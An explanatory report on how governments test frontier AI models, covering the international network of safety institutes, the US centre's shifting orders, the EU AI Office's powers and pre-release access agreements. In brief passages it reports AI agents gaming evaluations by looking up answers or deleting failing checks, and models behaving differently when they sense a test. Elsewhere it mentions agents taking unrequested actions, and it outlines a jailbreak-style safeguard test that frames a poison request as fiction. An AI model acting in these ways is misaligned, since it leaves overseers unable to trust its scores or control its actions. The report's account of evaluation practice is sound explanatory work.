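# US government AI evaluation, international competition and the network of national AI safety institutes

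## Why governments test AI models and how the international network began

A government evaluation of an AI model is a test that a public body runs to find out what the model can do and what people could do with it. The United Kingdom opened the first institute for this work in November 2023, and the United States followed in February 2024. Nine countries and the European Union now cooperate on such tests through a network that took its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, here "the Network"), in December 2025. These tests focus mostly on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

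### What goes into a test and what comes out

An evaluation needs a model, a set of tasks and a grader. If an official wants to know how much graduate-level chemistry a model can handle, a tester can give it 200 multiple-choice questions and use a short program to compare each answer with the key. Essays and plans have no key, so they are graded by a human expert or by a second language model that uses a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain to earn each score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, recommends checking a sample of the grading model's scores against human ones.

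The test produces a score with a margin of error. If the model gets 140 of the 200 questions right, its score is 70%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 76%. A rival model that scores 73% may therefore be no better at chemistry. The same model can also answer the same question differently on a second try, even when the tester sets its randomness to zero, because of how the provider's servers batch requests. So testers run each task several times and must decide how to score the attempts. If a model solves a hacking task on one attempt in five, its average score is 20%. If the tester gives credit for any success within five independent attempts, the chance of credit is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The average is useful to a buyer who wants to know how reliable the model is, and the second figure to someone worried about an attacker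 who can keep trying.

Officials and companies use these scores to make decisions, such as whether to introduce a rule or adopt a model. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises testers to first identify the decision, who will make it and which results would change it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the institutes as a "bridge" between scientific assessment and policy.

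In an automated test, such as the chemistry quiz, no human judges the individual answers. An agentic test measures a model working as an agent, which uses tools such as a web browser or a code runner and chooses each next step itself until it finishes or gives up. A tester might put the agent on an isolated computer network with a badly protected server and see whether it can fetch a hidden file. A program can often score this too, so a test can be both automated and agentic. In a safeguard test, the tester attacks the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse. The tester might reword a forbidden request for poison-making instructions as a scene in a novel, try a few hundred variations, and record how many get through.

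Capability elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and tuning to bring out what a model can do. A model may fail a programming task when it has to answer immediately but solve it when it can reason longer and run its own code. A tester who puts too little effort into elicitation will therefore underestimate what a skilled user could get the model to do. Testers can also overestimate a model by adjusting prompts until they fit the particular questions in the test. To guard against this, NAAIMES recommends using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the set for tuning, and the remaining 20–30%, kept unseen until tuning is over, for the reported score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, but its guide lists tuning and scoring on the same questions among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

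Even a carefully measured score can mislead. The model's training data may have included the questions. Agents have found shortcuts, such as looking up a benchmark's answers online or deleting the checks that their code fails. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and testers can only partly detect this because a model can react to such a cue without mentioning it. If a model fails a dangerous task, that shows only that this tester, with these tools, did not get it to succeed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical paper on AI governance, describes this as a general limit of evaluations, which can reveal a capability but cannot prove that it is absent.

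### Why governments run their own tests

Some of the knowledge needed to test AI models well is secret. To judge whether an answer about a pathogen or a nuclear device would help an attacker, a grader has to know what real attackers lack, and many of the people who know that work for defence and intelligence agencies. In November 2024 the US government set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), led by the US AI Safety Institute. It brought in the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Its remit covered nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024), a fact sheet from the National Institute of Standards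 and Technology (NIST), which housed the institute. The choice of agencies suggests that the need for secret knowledge was one reason for the taskforce, though the fact sheet doesn't make that argument explicitly.

Governments also have reason to doubt what companies report about themselves. A developer that tests its own model before selling it chooses which tests to run, how hard to try to elicit the model's capabilities, and what to publish. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes the institutes as "an independent counterweight to private sector safety claims". That independence is limited when the tester needs the company's cooperation to see a model before its release.

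A third motive is to learn how rival countries' AI compares with their own. The members did not include this in the Network's mission statement. The US government came close in the fact sheet, which lists maintaining American leadership in AI and preventing adversaries from misusing American technology among the aims of the TRAINS taskforce. Comparison is easiest with open-weight models. Anyone can download their trained parameters, so a government can test them without asking the developer, wherever the developer is.

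### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and launched its AI Safety Institute there. The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had started work in April, and the OECD (2026) counts it as the world's first government-backed AI safety body. According to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, its goals were to evaluate existing AI systems, do basic safety research, and share information with other national and international actors. NIST formally established the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. The Atlantic Council noted that by May 2024 Japan and Singapore had also founded institutes, and the EU had set up an AI Office with a safety unit.

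On 21 May 2024, at the next summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. The statement is loosely worded and lists steps the signatories "may" take, including sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and building evaluations jointly. The signatories also declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, went further at the summit and announced the network's launch.

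The Network's membership differs slightly from the list of Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy signed at Seoul, and CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) described both as potential members at that stage, but neither was in the group that met in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya joined without having signed. The ten founding members were the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya, and the Network still listed the same ten in July 2026. China, which had attended the Bletchley summit, was not a member, and Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted its absence.

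The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the Network's launch on 20 and 21 November 2024, and the US institute served as chair. The members brought the results of a first joint test and a statement on risk assessment, in which they agreed that assessments should be transparent and reproducible, among other things. They left the Network's governance, structure and meeting schedule for discussion at the event.

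### What the Network cannot do

The members adopted their founding text on 21 November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) runs to about a page and defines the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". It covers four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing, possibly with joint exercises
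- shared approaches to guidance, such as how to interpret test results
- inclusion of countries at all levels of development

The members state what they "aim", "intend" and "plan" to do. Each of the four areas is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the members undertook to pursue them "in line with our mandates". No member takes on a duty that another could enforce. The text has no clause on a secretariat, staff or a budget, and none that would let the Network demand a model from a developer or a test result from a member. The Network therefore depends on the people and powers that its members choose to lend.

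The money at the launch followed the same pattern. NIST announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content such as deepfakes, but the pledges came from individual governments and philanthropic funders, and the governments' shares ran through their own agencies and programmes. (The pledges add up to the announced total only if one counts a single year of South Korea's four-year programme.)

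Several members had little compulsory power to lend the Network anyway. The early institutes, those of the UK, the US and Japan, cannot impose sanctions or force a company to pause a deployment, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, which cites a 2024 study by Araujo, Fort and Guest.

### The name without "safety"

In February 2025 the British government changed the "Safety" in its institute's name to "Security", and in June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July the Network's directors met in Vancouver alongside a large machine-learning conference. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed nine members as represented, all but Kenya. The head of the South Korean institute afterwards gave an interview to MLex, a regulatory news service. Yoo (2025) reported in *AI safety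 institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* that the members had discussed a new name for the Network and that some had opposed it. They agreed to continue their joint safety research despite diverging national policies, and they expected the UK to take over the lead from the US after November.

The opposition had ended by early December 2025, when the members met in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS conference on AI research, and adopted the present name. The UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) cites the group's long-term priorities and the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology as reasons for the change. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, had already found the word "re-focus", which the UK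 government also used, in a draft document.

A stronger focus on measurement is a weak explanation for dropping the word "safety", because testing had been one of the four areas from the start. The members' stated purpose has changed more than their activity. In their 2024 mission statement, they wrote repeatedly of risks and of minimising harm. The British announcement of 2025 contains no mention of risk, and the case it makes for testing is that public trust helps countries adopt AI.

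Critics have written mostly about the wider series of name changes rather than the Network's own. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) compares the British and American changes with the titles of the international summits, which went from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. The paper concedes that each change had its own cause, but finds a common shift away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release, at least as the main public theme. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, objected to the British change for a different reason, the loss of work on bias, as The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

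The Network's activity since then gives some support to the first of these readings. In February 2026 the members published points of agreement from San Diego and announced a further meeting at the India AI Impact Summit. In July 2026 they met in Seoul with companies and civil society groups, again alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first joint guidance. The guidance covers only automated tests. It excludes safeguard tests, and it also excludes studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, which are among the tests most directly relevant to catastrophic misuse. The members may simply have chosen to begin with the easiest subject, since NAAIMES leaves room for the others in future publications and the members have said that they will give agents particular attention next. As of early December 2026, the Seoul meeting appears to be the Network's most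 recent.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* is harsher, arguing that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing and that the Network's coordinating role is therefore "increasingly nominal". The public record only partly supports this. US representatives went to Vancouver, NIST published the points of agreement on its website in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the July 2026 guidance builds openly on a NIST draft. However, membership and shared documents are weaker evidence than joint tests would be, and they do not establish whether American staff still take part in such tests.

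Others want the Network to have a larger role. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) called it one of the most tangible policy innovations to come out of the AI summits. Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, proposed linking the Network's institutes with the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 researchers. All 193 UN member states set up the panel by resolution, including China, which is not a member of the Network.

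## The institutes compared: mandates, budgets and legal powers

The members of the Network differ widely in what they can contribute. Under European Union law, officials can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. Britain has no such law but funds a large research staff. The United States is home to most of the leading developers and can draw on its intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories. However, its testing centre gets only about $10 million a year and has had no permanent director since summer 2026.

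### The US centre and its orders

The Commerce Department, not Congress, created the US centre. The department announced it, then called the AI Safety Institute, within days of President Biden signing Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* therefore dates it to November 2023 rather than to its formal start in February 2024. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute continued. Congress had already given NIST a general mandate to develop measurements and voluntary standards for AI, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and the Commerce Department can organise that work largely as it chooses. A commerce secretary can therefore rename the centre, change its orders or shrink it without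 a vote in Congress.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, used that freedom to turn the institute into CAISI on 3 June 2025. An early sign of change had come in February, when nobody from the institute went to the Paris AI summit. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said. The standards were voluntary and the institute had never been able to limit anyone, so his statement reflects the administration's politics more than the institute's work.

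The orders that came with the new name changed the centre's work, which now includes both testing American models for danger and reporting on the competition. In late November 2026 the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed much the same tasks that Investing News Network had reported in June 2025. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses what the AI systems of "adversaries" can do, how widely other countries are adopting them, and whether they contain backdoors (hidden ways for someone else to take control) or spread foreign influence.

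The last task NIST lists for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is to represent US interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". NIST doesn't name any government, but the most developed foreign regulation of AI is the EU's AI Act, and the office that enforces it also belongs to the network of national institutes. CAISI's testers are therefore supposed to agree on methods with their European colleagues while opposing at least some of the ways those colleagues might use them.

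More tasks followed in July 2025 with the White House's AI Action Plan. NIST (2026) counted more than 90 recommended actions in the plan and its own name in over 25 of them. Several concern testing directly:

- support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models
- build and maintain evaluations related to national security
- study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate"
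- publish guidelines that help federal agencies to run their own evaluations

The plan also gave NIST tasks that were less technical, such as removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. By March 2026 CAISI's focus areas included getting American AI adopted at home and abroad and tracking the competition with China.

CAISI was too small to do all this work alone. It chaired the TRAINS taskforce, through which it could call on specialists from other federal agencies. It had research or data-sharing agreements with outside groups, including METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. More than 290 organisations belonged to its AI consortium. It also had memoranda of understanding with frontier developers and with UK AISI, which allowed for early access to models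 and confidential sharing of results. These arrangements let CAISI do more with its budget, but much of its capacity belonged to other organisations.

None of them gives the centre power over a company. Pre-release testing under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Other offices in the Commerce Department do have compulsory tools, notably export controls.

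### Three directors in one year

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the administration hired a new director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired the appointee within days. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over the same month. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that he resigned after three months and that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been acting director since then. He also runs NIST, so CAISI has had at most part of his attention.

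The White House seems to have become involved at about the time of the first dismissal, before the centre had a lasting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre about six months before 12 October. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

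On 29 September Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. CAISI had become CAISSI by mid-October. ANI's *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI* reports that the order temporarily uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the "super intelligence" in the centre's name includes ordinary software and does not mean a machine smarter than people. The President's science adviser had until 28 November to send Congress a proposal for a permanent definition.

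On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main testing centre.

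The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can make recommendations, some of which may matter to testers. It had formally adopted a charter by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), and it has 120 days to deliver a report on AI risks and standards for advanced models (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). If that period began when the charter was adopted, the report is due around mid-February 2027. According to press accounts of the charter, the Force will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards.

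Such reports are currently voluntary. In October, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The ninth practice in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is "Notify Government", but companies are not required to follow any of the ten. Kupor wants more than self-reporting. "We’re not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he told CNBC on 12 October, as reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that independent auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance. In MeriTalk's account, he did not give CAISSI a role in this.

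### Reporting to the White House

Two news reports from the autumn of 2026 describe the White House taking more direct control of the centre. In October The Information, citing an unnamed White House official and an unnamed senior Commerce official, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November Associated Press, citing two unnamed former government officials, reported that officials at the centre "were asked to informally report" to a White House office. The reports differ on the form of the arrangement, but both describe closer White House control, which is fairly credible because they rely on different sources. In late November NIST's web page still described the centre as part of NIST and as only coordinating with the science office.

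Critics cited by AP fear that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, and that officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argues that choosing Clayton and Michael to help lead the Force turns model safety into a national-security matter, which favours secrecy and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

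AP gives no example of an altered finding. The worry is still reasonable, because a poor score for an American model or a good one for a Chinese model is now politically awkward, and testers without a statute have little basis for refusing an official who asks for a softer conclusion. But the critics may overstate how independent the centre was. AP calls it "an independent division", yet it already answered to a member of the cabinet, who had rewritten its orders in 2025. It did have distance from the President's advisers, because a science agency sat between them and the testers.

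Others, whom AP does not name, think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. The White House official who spoke to The Information made a similar case, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This argument has some merit, because a centre that helps test models before release needs someone who can settle disputes between agencies, and an acting director with another full-time job is badly placed to do that. Britain offers a partial precedent. When the government appointed Ian Hogarth in June 2023 to chair the taskforce that became UK AISI, it had him report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and the taskforce started with £100 million.

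The centre has so far followed only part of the British precedent, since AP reported the new reporting line but no new money. Both predictions could still come true, in which case the centre would have more money but say less in public. AP reported that it had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on models had stopped. It still publishes advice, such as the October guidance.

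### Checking the $10 million

AP reports that the centre is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Congress set aside the same amount for the AI Safety Institute in its 2024 spending legislation. The $10 million excludes the time of specialists from other agencies, so it understates what the US government spends on testing models.

AP's one-eighth ratio implies a British budget of about $80 million. UK AISI's own 2025 figure is £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is between eight and nine times the American sum, so AP's ratio is roughly right. However, this compares an American allocation with the British institute's own figure, rather than two sets of audited accounts. UK AISI also passes on part of its money as grants to outside researchers. Even a generous allowance for these differences would leave the American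 centre with a much smaller budget, though it has more tasks.

### Bills for a statutory centre

Congress considered giving the centre a legal basis in 2024. A Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the AI Safety Institute into law, and a House committee approved a bill for a similar centre at NIST. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

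As of early December 2026, the centre still rests on executive decisions. The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse when the new one meets in January 2027, so any remaining proposal for the centre will have to be reintroduced.

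The FRONTIER Act is the frontier-AI bill with the most visible activity. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, is reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The changes Lau and colleagues list would widen the reporting of safety incidents, require audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, and let states keep stricter laws of their own. They concern companies and states rather than the centre's legal status. Trahan has also criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a durable strategy with congressional authorisation, an objection that applies equally to CAISSI. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills. The appetite for AI legislation has grown over the past year, but it isn't yet clear whether a statute for the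 testing centre will be among the priorities.

### The United Kingdom: a large institute inside a ministry

UK AISI was not set up by statute either. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff are civil servants and a minister answers for it in Parliament. The government said at the launch in 2023 that the institute was not a regulator. It tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order a company to hand one over.

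In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said he wanted a law that would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. That independence would have moved UK AISI further from politicians, while CAISI has moved closer to them. No such law has been passed, and the institute remains inside the ministry.

Kyle changed the institute's emphasis when he renamed it in February 2025. He announced a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer work with the defence and cybersecurity agencies. He also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. These changes narrowed the range of risks it covered, much as the US government narrowed its own institute's range four months later. But unlike the US government, the British government did not publicly order its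 institute to assess the state of international competition or to resist foreign regulation.

The main difference is in continuity and staffing. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and has kept its funding through changes of government and name. It can afford researchers who develop testing methods as well as staff who run the tests, and it publishes software and research that other institutes use. No law requires it to publish, and a future minister could end the practice as easily as Lutnick rewrote CAISI's orders.

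### The European Union: the power to demand a model

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up through a January 2024 decision. The AI Act, which became law that summer, gives the Commission the powers that the Office exercises. These powers apply to general-purpose models, and the strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

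Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if the developer's documents are insufficient to show whether it obeys the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can hire independent experts to do the testing. Its request must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fine for refusing. If the evaluation reveals a serious problem, Article 93 allows the Commission to require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

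Article 101 sets the maximum fine for noncompliance at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, lower or raise the fine.

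These powers have been enforceable only since 2 August 2026. The Act does not require developers to get the Office's approval before they release a model, and American and British testers, working by agreement with developers, have often seen models earlier than European officials could have demanded access. The Office also needs people who know how to test models. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they cover everything from research policy to enforcement, and that year it sought outside contractors for about €9 million of technical help with safety.

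A company might cooperate more readily with a voluntary request from the European Commission when it knows that a compulsory one can follow. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can issue compulsory requests.

| | US: CAISSI | UK: UK AISI | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Executive decision, under NIST's general mandate (Dec 2026) | Executive decision, no statute (2026) | Commission decision (Jan 2024) and AI Act (in force Aug 2024) |
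| **Main task** | Evaluate US and "adversary" systems, help write voluntary standards (NIST, Nov 2026) | Research and test serious security risks (since Feb 2025) | Enforce the rules for general-purpose models (since Aug 2026) |
| **Yearly budget** | $10 million (Associated Press, Nov 2026) | £66 million (institute's own figure, 2025) | Part of the Commission's budget (2026) |
| **Staff** | "Tiny" (Associated Press, Nov 2026) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | More than 125, on all tasks (2025) |
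| **Chain of command** | NIST and the Commerce Secretary, with informal reporting to the White House (Nov 2026) | Science and technology ministry (2026) | European Commission (2026) |
| **Power to compel** | None (Dec 2026) | None (2026) | Documents, model access, corrective measures and fines (since 2 Aug 2026) |
| **Publishing** | By choice; halt in research reported (Associated Press, Nov 2026) | By choice, regular (2025) | Must protect trade secrets when it handles companies' information (AI Act, Article 78) |

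### The smaller institutes

South Korea is the other member whose institute has a basis in law. The government opened the institute in November 2024 within ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it by name. The institute does research and testing, while the science ministry enforces the Act. Fines are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year. Fines that small would hardly affect a frontier developer, so the Act does more to secure the institute's existence than to increase its influence over developers.

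Japan's institute, which opened in February 2024, is strongest at coordination. It is housed in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, and brings together many other ministries and agencies. It has published guides on how to evaluate AI systems and how to attack them in tests. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties, and the institute relies on companies to follow advice voluntarily.

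Singapore's government chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in May 2024. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million of public money for research on trustworthy technology. Basing the institute at a university puts its researchers further from ministers than their British counterparts, but it also leaves most dealings with companies to the government's media and technology regulator.

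Canada's institute, too, mainly pays for research. The government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year on average. Some of that goes to projects that academics propose through CIFAR, a research organisation, and some to work that the government directs through its National Research Council. (The Canadian institute also goes by the initials CAISI, which makes documents from 2025 and 2026 easy to confuse.)

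France created INESIA in January 2025 without creating a new legal body. It brings together four existing organisations: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer-science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. The Prime Minister's office for defence and national security and the economy ministry's directorate for business steer it jointly. INESIA therefore began with experienced testers and laboratories, but the testers still work for four different employers. Because France is in the EU, the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models also apply there.

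Australia belonged to the Network for a year before it announced an institute. In November 2025 the government promised A$29.9 million for one inside its industry department, to open in early 2026. Kenya, the only African member, also joined without a dedicated testing institute, and its government has taken part directly. Kenya's membership shows that the Network uses the word "institute" loosely and that members differ widely in staffing. A joint test may bring together one government with a hundred specialists and another with a few officials.

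India has an institute but is not a member of the Network. The government announced the institute in January 2025 under the electronics ministry's IndiaAI programme, as a hub that assigns projects to universities and other research centres. Much of its planned work concerns Indian data and languages, which tests written in English cover poorly.

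## How governments get access to models before release

A government that wants to test an unreleased model usually has to get it from a company that is free to refuse. If the company agrees, the two sides still have to settle which version the testers receive, how long they have it, where they work on it and who else in government may take part.

Government testers can use a model through an account on the developer's computers or receive a copy of its parameters. An account is safer for the developer, which can close it at any time. A copy lets the testers work without the developer watching, but they then have to protect some of the developer's most valuable property from theft. The version of the model also affects what a test can show. If the public version refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns something about the safeguards but not whether the model could give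 the answer without them. To measure that ability, the tester needs a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Tests of the safeguards themselves should use a version as close as possible to the one customers will use.

### Agreements between companies and the US centre

The US AI Safety Institute made its first access agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company signed a memorandum under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that such memoranda are not legally binding. A company could therefore send a model late, or not at all, without breaking a contract. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the agreements did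 not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

CAISI narrowed the second gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's orders and the AI Action Plan. The terms are public only in outline, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test models before release, assess them afterwards and do other research. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that they are not required to. Evaluators from other agencies may join a test, and they give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce.

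The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret knowledge about weapons. But the company may then receive results that staff without security clearances cannot check.

NIST announced no minimum period of access and no requirement that companies wait for the results. Based on the public terms, a developer can decline to submit a model, leave its safeguards on, or launch as planned. CAISI had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. That total seems to include tests done after release, so it doesn't show how often officials had access to a model before the public did.

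Lutnick had also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. Four weeks after the May announcement, Trump signed an order giving other agencies the lead in judging the models most capable of hacking.

### Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June 2026 followed months of concern about AI and hacking. In April Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. An early draft of the order called on developers to give the government such models up to 90 days before release, according to Politico, as cited in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and the version he signed limits the period to 30 days.

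The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 sets up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets that designation. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials.
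3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the third step's 30 days back from a model's limited release, although news accounts often say they count back from its public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 15 October, the government's access could begin on 1 September, about six weeks before the public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offers five days is still within the order's terms.

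NIST has a small part in this process. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design the benchmark and the framework. The order does not list NIST among those the NSA director consults about a particular model, and it does not mention CAISI. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens could stay below the threshold. CAISI's own agreements would then be the main route to testing it.

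The final clause of section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as the basis for a licence, but the clause doesn't stop them from using other laws. Section 5 preserves every department's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's export controls. It also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that suspected officials of leaking its model would have to rely on some other law.

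The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises having the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The Congressional Research Service worries more that developers could decline to take part, that officials could define covered models too narrowly, or that the review could be too short to reveal the risks. It adds that storing sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

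### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Three weeks after the signing, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the US government's first such request before a launch. An unnamed source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

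OpenAI agreed but was publicly reluctant. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), the company said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and called this a "short-term step". CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given the model a green light, and OpenAI released it two days later. A White House official disputed the source's description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

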